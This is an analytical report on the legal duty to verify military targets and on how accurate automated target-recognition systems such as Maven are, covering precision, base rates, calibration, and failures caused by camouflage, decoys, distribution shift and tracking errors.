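V(effect) is the military value of what the attack is meant to achieve, and P(effect) is the chance of achieving it. V(harm) is the weight of the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target, and P(harm) is the chance of causing it. The two probabilities break down further:

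P(effect) = P(correct identification) × P(destruction) × N

P(harm) = P(misidentification) × P(destruction)

N is the strength of the link between destroying the target and achieving the wider effect. Killing an insurgent commander may achieve little if a capable deputy takes over the next day, so N is low in that case.

If the weapon is equally likely to destroy the object whatever it turns out to be, P(destruction) cancels out. If every misidentified object is also a protected one, the chance of misidentification is simply 1 minus the chance of correct identification. The inequality then gives a minimum level of certainty:

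P(correct identification) > V(harm) ÷ (V(harm) + N × V(effect))

In an example with invented values, mistakenly attacking a house would cause harm with a weight of 10. If the attacker believes that a low-level fighter worth 5 is inside, and N is 1, the attack requires certainty above 67% (10 ÷ 15). For a commander worth 40, the threshold falls to 20% (10 ÷ 50). If the building might instead be a full school, with a harm of 400, even an attack on the commander requires certainty above 91% (400 ÷ 440).

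A 20% chance of being right is hard to accept, because four out of five such attacks could hit the wrong house. It would also fail Norway's test. Schmitt and Schauss say that speculation can never justify an attack, and they warn that nobody can put exact numbers on the values in the formulae and that commanders should not use them to calculate an answer. But they accept that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite a "significant likelihood" of misidentification.

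Two other scholars set firmer minimums. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers from American law on police searches. An attacker would need reasonable suspicion to strike enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause to strike objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence to strike civilians taking part in hostilities. Adil Haque would always require the evidence that a target is lawful to clearly outweigh the evidence that it is protected, and would demand more certainty as the target's military value falls. He argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop somebody who may kill. Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque relies on ideas from outside the law. But his fixed minimum prevents the 20% result and still lets the required certainty vary above that minimum.

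The inequality also depends on the attacker's own estimate of the doubt. An analyst with a ten-year-old record of a barracks may be sincerely 99% sure, which would meet even the 91% threshold in the school example. Haque guards against this by requiring evidence reliable enough to support a belief at all, but his proposal appears to cover only persons. For a building, the attacker has to catch the error by assessing the reliability of the evidence before weighing the probabilities.

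### When a mistake is lawful

The ICRC's 1973 draft offered governments two versions of the duty. Under the first, attackers "shall ensure" that they have duly identified their objectives as military. Under the second, they would take all reasonable steps to do so. Britain called the first unrealistic, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". Lawyers therefore describe verification as an obligation of conduct, not of result, meaning that the law judges how the attacker went about verifying the target.

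"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. An attacker may take into account the danger to a reconnaissance team or a shortage of drones. Feasibility also depends on the attacker's capabilities, so a check that a militia cannot make may be feasible for an air force with satellites.

Suppose a medical charity moves into an empty army depot overnight without telling anyone. Before approving a dawn strike on the depot, an officer reviews the previous evening's images, compares two independent sources and checks the no-strike list. If nothing more was feasible, the officer has complied with the duty of verification, even though the strike hits a clinic. An officer who relied on last year's record without opening those images would have breached that duty, even if the charity had never come and the depot was still full of ammunition.

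Lawyers disagree about whether a strike on the wrong target violates the principle of distinction if the officer took care to identify it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) starts from an objective test, under which the target must actually be a military objective and a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful. It acknowledges that the United States considers the obligation met if the attacker's belief was reasonable and in good faith. The Yugoslavia tribunal also asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. The reasonable-belief test suits a rule for people who must decide before they know the outcome, and like the objective test, it does not excuse carelessness.

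### Carelessness, recklessness and war crimes

A breach of the law of war is not always a war crime. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) gives the example of the rule that prisoners of war may have musical instruments, which no war crimes law appears to enforce. Failing to take precautions is also not a war crime in itself, as Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains. The relevant crime is attacking civilians or civilian objects, and whether an attacker has committed it depends on the attacker's state of mind.

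The officer who left the images unopened was negligent, because they should have seen the risk but did not. If an analyst warns an officer that ambulances have been arriving at the depot, and the officer approves the strike without looking into it, the officer is reckless, because they know of the risk and go ahead anyway. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends partly on which law applies.

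The Protocol criminalises "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness but not mere negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, uses the word "intentionally", and its Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. The Just Security analysis concludes that even gross negligence falls short under the Statute, which the United States has not joined.

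Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, takes a position between the two. He finds that the case law of international tribunals includes recklessness, but only under specific, limited conditions. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness behind the strike on a school in Minab may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school.

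The Asser Institute's argument narrows the gap between these positions. A gross failure to verify can be evidence that the attacker intended to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk, so prosecutors could use it even in a court that requires intent. But it is not conclusive, because an officer may also leave an image unopened out of tiredness or because the office is badly run. The warning about the ambulances would be much stronger proof, because it shows what the officer knew.

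Ordinary military law can punish conduct that falls short of a war crime. Article 92 of the American military code punishes dereliction of duty, including when it results from negligence. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it. The Just Security analysis describes this as a more realistic route than a war crimes charge when a strike results from outdated records. But Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to correct the records.

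## How automated recognition works and how its accuracy is measured

Commanders who rely on recognition software to verify a target need to know how often it is wrong, and so does anyone who later judges whether they took enough care. The error rate depends partly on how the system turns sensor data into an alert and partly on how many of the objects in view are real targets, which no supplier can know in advance.

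### From sensor to alert

Suppose a drone is filming a road, and software searches the video for mobile rocket launchers.

1. **Sensor input.** Each video frame reaches the software as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. From several kilometres away, a lorry may fill only a few dozen pixels. Other systems start from radar echoes, infrared images or radio signals.
2. **Detection.** The software draws a box around each region that probably contains an object. If it misses a launcher here, the later steps never examine it.
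3. **Classification.** The software compares the contents of each box with its target profiles. Engineers can store a profile explicitly, such as a library of radar pulse patterns. A neural network learns its profiles from examples and holds them in millions of numerical weights, so nobody can read them as a description.
4. **Confidence score.** The software gives each possible type a number between 0 and 1.
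5. **Threshold.** Somebody has set a cut-off, say 0.8, and the software discards anything that scores lower.
6. **Alert.** What remains appears on an operator's screen or goes to another program.

Many current vision models carry out detection and classification in a single pass.

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software platform for targeting. In broad terms, its models classify objects and assign confidence scores, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that potential targets in live drone or satellite video then appear inside a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources.

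In a neural network, the confidence scores usually come from a formula called softmax, which converts the raw score z for each type into a share of 1:

score(type i) = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If the raw scores are 4.0 for a launcher, 1.45 for a lorry and 0.6 for a bus, the shares are about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The shares always add up to 1, even if the object is a mobile crane and the model has no category for cranes. The crane may get a high share for launcher because it looks even less like a lorry or a bus.

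### Training data

Engineers train a model by showing it images labelled with the right answers, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights slightly to reduce them. They repeat this many thousands of times. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform's recognition models, began in 2017 by applying this method to drone video. Its early models could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake before the team repurposed them for the battlefield, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026 (Texas Public Radio, *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, 2026).

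Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images, but their work was inconsistent and they sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the American agency that analyses satellite imagery and took over Maven's vision models, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Ukraine has built a training set of 5 million annotated battlefield frames, according to its Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

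Engineers hold back some of the labelled images for testing, because a model can do well on images it has in effect memorised during training. They score the model's answers against the labels, so if a labeller marked an inflatable decoy as a launcher, an answer of "launcher" counts as correct.

### Four ways to count errors

Suppose the drone and others like it film 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. The software raises an alert for 90% of the launchers and for 1% of the other vehicles. A confusion matrix sets out the results by comparing what each vehicle was with what the software reported.

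| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 45 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Other vehicle | About 100 false positives | About 9,850 true negatives |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 45 ÷ 50 = 90%
- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) ≈ 100 ÷ 9,950 ≈ 1%
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) ≈ 45 ÷ 145 ≈ 31%
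- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all objects ≈ 9,895 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 99%

Accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare. A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate even though more than two-thirds of its alerts are false. A system that never raised an alert would score 99.5%, because it would be wrong only about the 50 launchers. An operator deciding whether to trust an alert needs the precision, and a commander worried about undetected launchers needs the sensitivity.

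Systems that sort objects into many types have a larger confusion matrix, with a row and a column for each type. The matrix shows which types the system mixes up. Mistaking a tank for a self-propelled gun and mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier count as one error each in the overall accuracy, but only the second could lead to an unlawful attack.

### Why most alerts can be false

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. Here it is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. There are 199 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a 1% error rate among them produces about twice as many alerts as the launchers do. For any base rate b, Bayes' rule gives:

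precision = (sensitivity × b) ÷ (sensitivity × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

A test range can hide this problem. If engineers test the same software on 500 images of launchers and 500 of other vehicles, it produces 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. On the road, its detection and false-alarm rates are the same, but its precision is 31% because launchers make up a much smaller share of the vehicles.

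Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more launchers. The table uses invented rates to show how this might work for the same 10,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Launchers found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 49 | About 498 | 9% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 35 | About 10 | 78% |

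The best threshold depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst has time to examine every box, the low threshold may be reasonable, because a false alert adds only a minute of work. A weapon that attacks whatever exceeds the threshold would, even at the high threshold, attack about 10 other vehicles for every 35 launchers.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is a launcher only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. The softmax formula does not guarantee calibration, but engineers can check it by collecting, say, 100 test objects that scored about 0.9 and counting the launchers. If there are only 70, the system is overconfident, and they can rescale its scores. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), who are developing an AI assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts, cite evidence from aerial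 monitoring that models can make overconfident errors.

Scores can also lose their calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrated them on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. The starting odds of a launcher were even, and a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1, so an image with that score multiplied the odds by nine. On the road, the starting odds are 1 to 199, and the same image raises them to only 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%.

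Under the legal standards in the previous section, a commander who had to find a target more likely than not to be lawful might think a score of 0.9 easily met the test, when the vehicle was almost certainly not even a launcher. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in war they usually have to estimate it.

A calibrated 0.9 would still say nothing about how many launchers the system misses.

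### When a second check helps

A second check can raise precision sharply if it is independent of the first. Suppose each of the 145 vehicles that triggered an alert goes through another check with the same error rates, perhaps one that uses intercepted radio signals instead of video. On average, it confirms 90% of the 45 launchers, or 40.5, and 1% of the roughly 100 false alerts, or about one. Precision rises to about 98% (40.5 ÷ 41.5).

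The odds show why. A positive result is 90 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (90% ÷ 1%), so each independent positive result multiplies the odds by 90:

1 : 199 → 90 : 199 → 8,100 : 199

However, requiring an alert from both checks means missing 9 or 10 of the 50 launchers, compared with 5 for one check. A command that wanted to miss fewer could send every vehicle through both checks and act on an alert from either. It would then find 49 or 50 launchers but get about 198 false alerts, and precision would fall to 20%.

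These calculations hold only if the two checks are fully independent, meaning that for objects of the same true type, an error in one check does not make an error in the other more likely. Running the same software again on the same frame does not meet this condition. It returns the same 145 alerts, so the precision stays at 31%, although an operator who sees two confirmations may feel much surer.

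Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 20 of the 100 false alerts are lorries carrying drainpipes, which fool both checks, and the rest are unrelated mistakes. The second check passes all 20 lorries and about one of the other 80 false alerts. It still confirms 40 or 41 launchers, but the precision is only about 66%.

A second source is therefore a weaker check when the same problem could make both sources wrong. Two models trained on the same mislabelled images can share their mistakes, and two analysts who examine the same blurred photograph can both misread a shadow. Different sensors generally do better, although a full-size metal decoy can deceive both a camera and a radar. The NGA is working on models that combine optical images, radar, infrared and signals data, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

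### Combining evidence over time

A recognition system can also track an object for longer and combine the estimates it makes each second. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tested this for a fighter aircraft classifying another aircraft nearby. They simulated 500 flight paths, each lasting 20 seconds, for each of eight types, including bombers, civilian airliners, military helicopters and air-to-air missiles. Every second, three classifiers estimated the type from speed, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and the strength of the radar reflection.

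On their own, the classifiers were right 81%, 76% and 74% of the time. The researchers combined them using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence in which a system can assign belief to a group of answers as well as to a single one. The classifier with 81% accuracy, for example, leaves 19% of its belief on "any of the eight types". Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs of two sources, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest:

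m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the beliefs from the two sources, A is a possible answer or group of answers, and K is the total belief in contradictory combinations.

With this rule, the three classifiers together reached 84%, and adding the evidence from earlier seconds raised this to 85%. The study's own version reached 88%. When the evidence conflicts over two similar types, this version moves belief to a joint answer such as "bomber or civilian airliner". A pilot may well prefer that to a confident mistake. But the study counts a joint answer as correct if it includes the true type, so some of the 88% may be answers that leave open whether the aircraft is civilian.

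The researchers then used a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict whether the other aircraft was hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. It was right 93% of the time when it classified each second separately. Combining its results over time with Dempster's rule reduced its accuracy to 85%.

An aircraft's type stays the same throughout a flight, but its behaviour can change within seconds. Suppose the accumulated evidence puts 98% of belief on non-hostile, 1% on hostile and 1% on "unknown". The aircraft then turns towards the fighter, and evidence from the latest second puts 80% on hostile, 10% on non-hostile and 10% on unknown. Dempster's rule combines these into about 92% non-hostile, because the old evidence outweighs the new.

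Bhutia and colleagues therefore measure how far the new evidence differs from the old. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the system drops the old evidence and starts again from the latest second. This restored accuracy to 93%, the same as the decision tree without memory. The researchers report that their method gave more confidence to correct predictions than the tree did, which could help a pilot, but it was not correct more often. One bad sensor reading could also make the system discard several seconds of good evidence, a risk that the average accuracy does not show.

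All these figures come from simulated data. The simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half the cruising speed of a real one. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, accuracy in identifying intent fell from 93% to 87% at a moderate level and to 75% at the highest level.

Predicting hostility also requires more than recognising an aircraft. The study defines an aircraft as attacking if it points towards the fighter and is getting closer, and as hostile if it is attacking and belongs to a type with a medium or high threat level. The decision tree receives measures of the same behaviour the researchers used to label the data. Its 93% score therefore mainly reflects how well it reproduces their rule, which nobody checked against what pilots intended.

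Under this rule, an airliner could also be classed as hostile. The system assigns a medium threat level to anything it cannot classify as either a bomber or a civilian airliner, so an airliner it fails to recognise could fit the definition if it is on a converging course. The definitions also overlap, so an attacking aircraft with a medium threat level counts as suspicious too.

### Maven's published accuracy

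The best-known accuracy figures for a system in military use date from 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in difficult conditions. These figures do not measure how well the models worked in 2026, when American forces used the platform in the war with Iran.

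No official accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* states that Maven has improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no number and doesn't name the objects or terrain. The claim is therefore hard to assess, especially as Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to compare algorithms with people because it lacked a human baseline. The 84% figure provides a human baseline, but only for one group of analysts in one set of tests.

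Officials have been more willing to publish figures on speed. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told a conference that Maven had cut one targeting cell's timeline from hours to minutes during an exercise. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he said that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80% in a year. The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

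In 2024 the NGA began a pilot scheme to accredit models. Via Satellite (2024) described it as an evaluation of how developers build and test a model. The agency later accredited two models, one of them Maven's own, and introduced a standard "model card", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. By May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit models for a 90-day review. Accreditation is evidence that somebody outside the development team examined the tests, but without the test scores, outsiders cannot tell how many false alerts an accredited model produces.

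Most of the newer public information comes from Manson's book, although much of it concerns earlier years. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that when Maven's models first reached special forces in Somalia in 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, which means a precision below 50%. Models with a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Retraining then began to raise them, but Manson gave no figure for the recovery. She also said that accuracy on ships was still below what anyone would want, even after a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels.

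*Point, click, destroy* also cites the book's figure that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search area of 100 square kilometres would contain 1,000 false detections. If the area also contained 50 launchers and Maven found every one, fewer than 5% of its detections would be correct. Maven's actual precision in Ukraine can't be calculated this way because the number of real targets is unknown, but the example shows that the 60% success rate is a poor guide to how many detections an analyst has to reject.

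The same review describes a case in which the software detected a person faster than an analyst did. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when the analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Detection this fast could save lives if it were reliable, but the team already knew that somebody was there, and one video is not enough to measure how often the software would miss people or report people who weren't there.

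### Ukraine's figures and what they measure

The most recent official figure comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which said in August 2026 that an automated system detects 70% of all targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, Janes reports. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* adds that this applies by day and by night.

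The 70% figure measures sensitivity, and neither account gives a false-positive rate. The figure also depends on how the ministry counted "all targets". If analysts made the reference list by watching the same videos, a well-camouflaged gun that both they and the software missed would not count as a miss, and the true sensitivity would be lower than 70%.

Other figures from Ukraine measure speed or success in hitting a chosen target, not whether the target was identified correctly. The headline figure in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* is that software can detect Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, which is a large improvement.

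A direct comparison between people and software does not always measure how well they identify targets. In the Brazilian pilot study, the AI assistant and four analysts took a multiple-choice test on the air force's manual for identifying electronic targets. The assistant scored 8 out of 10, the same as the human score, and finished in 7 minutes, while the analysts took 26 on average. But the questions were about antennas and electromagnetic waves, so they tested knowledge of the manual, not the ability to recognise a radar in an image.

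The table shows which of the three questions about a target (type, lawfulness and approval) each of the main figures addresses.

| Figure | What it measures | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, about 60%; analysts, 84% | Share of test objects identified successfully | Type |
| Maven in Somalia, more than half of detections wrong | Precision | Type |
| Maven in Ukraine, ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Density of false positives | Type |
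| Ukrainian system, 70% of targets | Sensitivity | Presence of a target, and perhaps its type |
| Bhutia and colleagues, 88% | Accuracy on simulated aircraft | Type |
| Bhutia and colleagues, 93% | Agreement with a rule about type and behaviour | Type, plus an inference about hostility |
| Maven, hours to minutes | Speed of the targeting process | None |
| Ukrainian drones, one or two per target | Success in reaching the chosen object | None |

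The 93% figure is the most relevant to lawfulness, because hostile behaviour can be evidence of an aircraft's legal status, but a rule based on course and distance is not enough to determine that status. The nearest thing to a published measurement of whether the object is the approved one is the NGA's claim that Maven can match human performance at tracking. The agency has not published how often its software loses a vehicle or switches to another.

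## Why automated recognition errs in the field

Most accuracy tests use images similar to the model's training images, often taken in the same places with the same sensors. Field conditions differ, which is how the success rate of Maven's models could fall from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift. The model keeps applying statistical patterns from its training images where they no longer hold.

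### The vehicle and its background

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested whether it could recognise them at a factory, in an urban area and in woodland. The network named the right type in 96.8% of fresh images from the training scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from the new scenes.

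The network had learned to identify vehicles partly from the ground around them. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network again on what was left. It still named the right type in 75.6% of images from the training scenes, where guessing would give 2.5%, but in only 6.9% from the new scenes. Training on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network there. But the vehicle-only network reached 94.7% in the training scenes, so the background seems to explain only some of the drop in accuracy. Its real share could be larger, because the "vehicle-only" images kept a margin of ground around each vehicle.

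A recognition network can learn to use the background as a proxy for the vehicle. Suppose every training photograph of a launcher was taken on grass and every one of a lorry on tarmac. Grass then predicts "launcher" perfectly, and nothing in the training procedure favours the launch tubes over the grass. A network that relies on the grass will still score well if the test images have the same flaw. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark in this field for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it, and 73.3% with the vehicles blanked out.

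Other researchers warned about MSTAR's backgrounds as early as 2004, and better training material has not fixed the problem. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images matched Shaya's network on complete MSTAR images but scored 6 points higher when given only the backgrounds.

### Unfamiliar angles and unfamiliar vehicles

A vehicle also looks different when seen from another height. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. If air defences force a drone to fly lower than planned, its target recognition may therefore become much less accurate, even over familiar ground.

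New vehicle types cause a different kind of error, because a classifier with no "unknown" option labels them as a type it knows. Shaya tested a similar case by giving the network images of 30 types at the test angle but none of the other 10. With a 45-degree gap, it recognised the 10 withheld types only 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it knew from that angle. It recognised the same 10 types 22.4% of the time when it had no images of any type at that angle, so adding images of the other 30 had made it worse at recognising them.

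A user would have had little warning, because the network correctly identified the 30 familiar types about 69% of the time. With a 15-degree gap, the effect almost disappeared. Every vehicle was civilian, so the test did not measure how often the network would label an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as military.

### Rain, camouflage and distance

The pattern of an obstruction can affect automated recognition more than how much of the vehicle it hides. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with artificial obstructions drawn over them. One model recognised 81% of the vehicles in clear photographs. Vertical bars over about 80% of the image lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points, while simulated rain over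 the same share lowered it by 60. Bars leave whole parts visible, such as a turret or a row of wheels, whereas rain streaks break up every outline. The simulated rain was grey lines drawn on the photographs, so the test does not show how heavy real rain would have to be to have the same effect.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), another TNO team, tested a detector on real camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained it on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and scored it by mean average precision, which measures, out of 100, how accurately a detector names each vehicle's type and draws a box around the vehicle. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage sheets.

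Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground in which a person could easily see the vehicle. The detector's main difficulty was telling vehicle types apart, because six of the seven types in the camouflage test had a similar arrangement of turret, barrel, hull and tracks. In images taken from the air, the software would also have to find the vehicle.

Distance makes a target harder to find. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on footage of people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. A consortium of European research institutes and arms makers had filmed the footage. The models only had to tell people from vehicles. Even so, none scored above 10 out of 100 on a similar measure for objects smaller than 32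 by 32 pixels in footage from the air. Most scored above 50 on large objects without further training.

The scoring was strict, and a model could lose marks for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. None of the models had trained on the consortium's military footage, so a purpose-built system should do better. But a vehicle of 30 pixels offers few details to any system, and a red cross on its side may take up one or two pixels.

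### Decoys, disguises and look-alikes

A decoy is an object made to fit the target profile, so a good one fools a classifier even when it is working as designed. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the software raised 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If the enemy adds 50 decoys that trigger alerts as often as real launchers do, the software raises 45 more false alerts, and precision falls from 31% to about 24%.

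Disguise can make a military object look civilian. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested shore cameras that watch for hostile uncrewed boats. Hull patterns designed to deceive the software prevented detection in up to 29% of cases, but never made it report a hostile boat as harmless. Physical disguise was more effective and could pass both the camera and a radar check that confirms an object is present.

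Defenders can respond by watching how a boat moves, but civilian boats can move like attacking ones. Reifschneider combined two motion checks, one on a boat's speed and one on how fast it closes on the site it might attack. Together they wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels overall and 12.3% of recreational boats. On a summer weekend with 1,000 pleasure boats offshore, that would mean about 123 false alarms, even if no attacker was present.

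Some military vehicles look the same whichever side owns them. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels a friendly T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence because its training data contained T-72s only as enemy vehicles. Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72s, so a classifier used in their war could identify the type of tank perfectly and still fail to distinguish friendly tanks from hostile ones.

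### When the tracker switches objects

Tracking software follows a chosen object from one video frame to the next, usually by searching near its last position for something that looks similar. If a second vehicle of the same type passes in front of the first, the best match may be the wrong vehicle. The label on the screen need not change when this happens, because it still gives the correct vehicle type.

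Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, tested 11 trackers, each following many objects at once, on seven videos from a drone that turned, climbed and zoomed sharply. The best tracker confused one object's identity with another's 256 times, and the worst did so 6,452 times. *JitTrack* (2026) points out that such counts can be misleading, because a tracker that fails to detect many objects also has fewer chances to mix them up.

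How long the tracker holds one object before its first failure matters more for a weapon. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, by Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026) at the French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis, reports tests of this on drone videos with added artificial obstructions. The researchers ran two leading trackers at 10 updates a second, about the rate a small onboard computer can manage. In videos with similar objects nearby, one tracker kept the target for an average of 51% of the video before first losing it, and the other for 61%.

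Slow hardware is part of the problem. On the same videos without the added obstructions, one of the trackers held its target for 77% of the video at 30 updates a second and for 56% at 10. Tests on a powerful desktop computer can therefore overstate how well the same software will work on a drone.

### What an image cannot show

Better training could in principle stop the classifier from associating grass with launchers. The classifier would then rely on the launcher's shape, which is a much better feature but still only a proxy for the launcher's legal status. Training on the label "launcher", however extensive, cannot teach a model whether attacking a particular launcher is lawful today.

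An army lorry leaving a besieged town may be carrying shells, or the army may have lent it to the town council to evacuate a care home. If the canvas is down, the lorry can look identical from above in either case. A thermal camera may show a warm engine and perhaps warm patches under the canvas, but not whether the passengers are soldiers, prisoners or patients.

An attacker is not allowed to strike soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Surrender is sometimes visible, and a sharp enough picture can show a crew standing beside its tank with raised hands. A vehicle classifier will still output only "tank" unless its designers have given it some way to recognise surrender. If the crew has surrendered by radio and is waiting inside for instructions, the picture will show no sign of the surrender.

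Longer observation recovers some of this information. A drone that watched the lorry being loaded might have seen wheelchairs, but only if someone had been watching an hour earlier and had kept track of the right lorry since.

### Recognition in Ukraine

In Ukraine, software searches video from the front for possible targets, and other software steers drones through the last part of their flight. The video searching has grown quickly. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a Ukrainian deputy defence minister's 2025 figure of more than 50,000 video streams a month, which is half the figure the ministry reported in August 2026.

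The second use, terminal guidance, lets a drone continue its approach alone when jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot, as often happens. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from about 10–20% to 70–80%. But CSIS also says that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a specific point. That may be good enough for hitting a lorry in an open field, but less so if the lorry is parked against an inhabited house.

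Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer estimates automatic recognition captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This seems to conflict with the defence ministry's much higher figure of 70%, but the two may describe different software, and the ministry may not have counted camouflaged vehicles that nobody spotted. The developer's explanation is consistent with the TNO results, where camouflage lowered the detector's score by about a third even in close-up photographs.

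Russian systems have had similar trouble. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggested that these drones could strike some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. Armies choose which videos to publish, so nobody can work out an error rate from them.

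Newer Ukrainian drones may do better. In June 2026 the defence ministry said that a neural network lets its mid-range drones identify targets and tell decoys from real Russian equipment (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) places this identification in the final phase of flight. Judging the claim about decoys would require counts of the decoys the drones still hit and the real vehicles they passed over as fakes.

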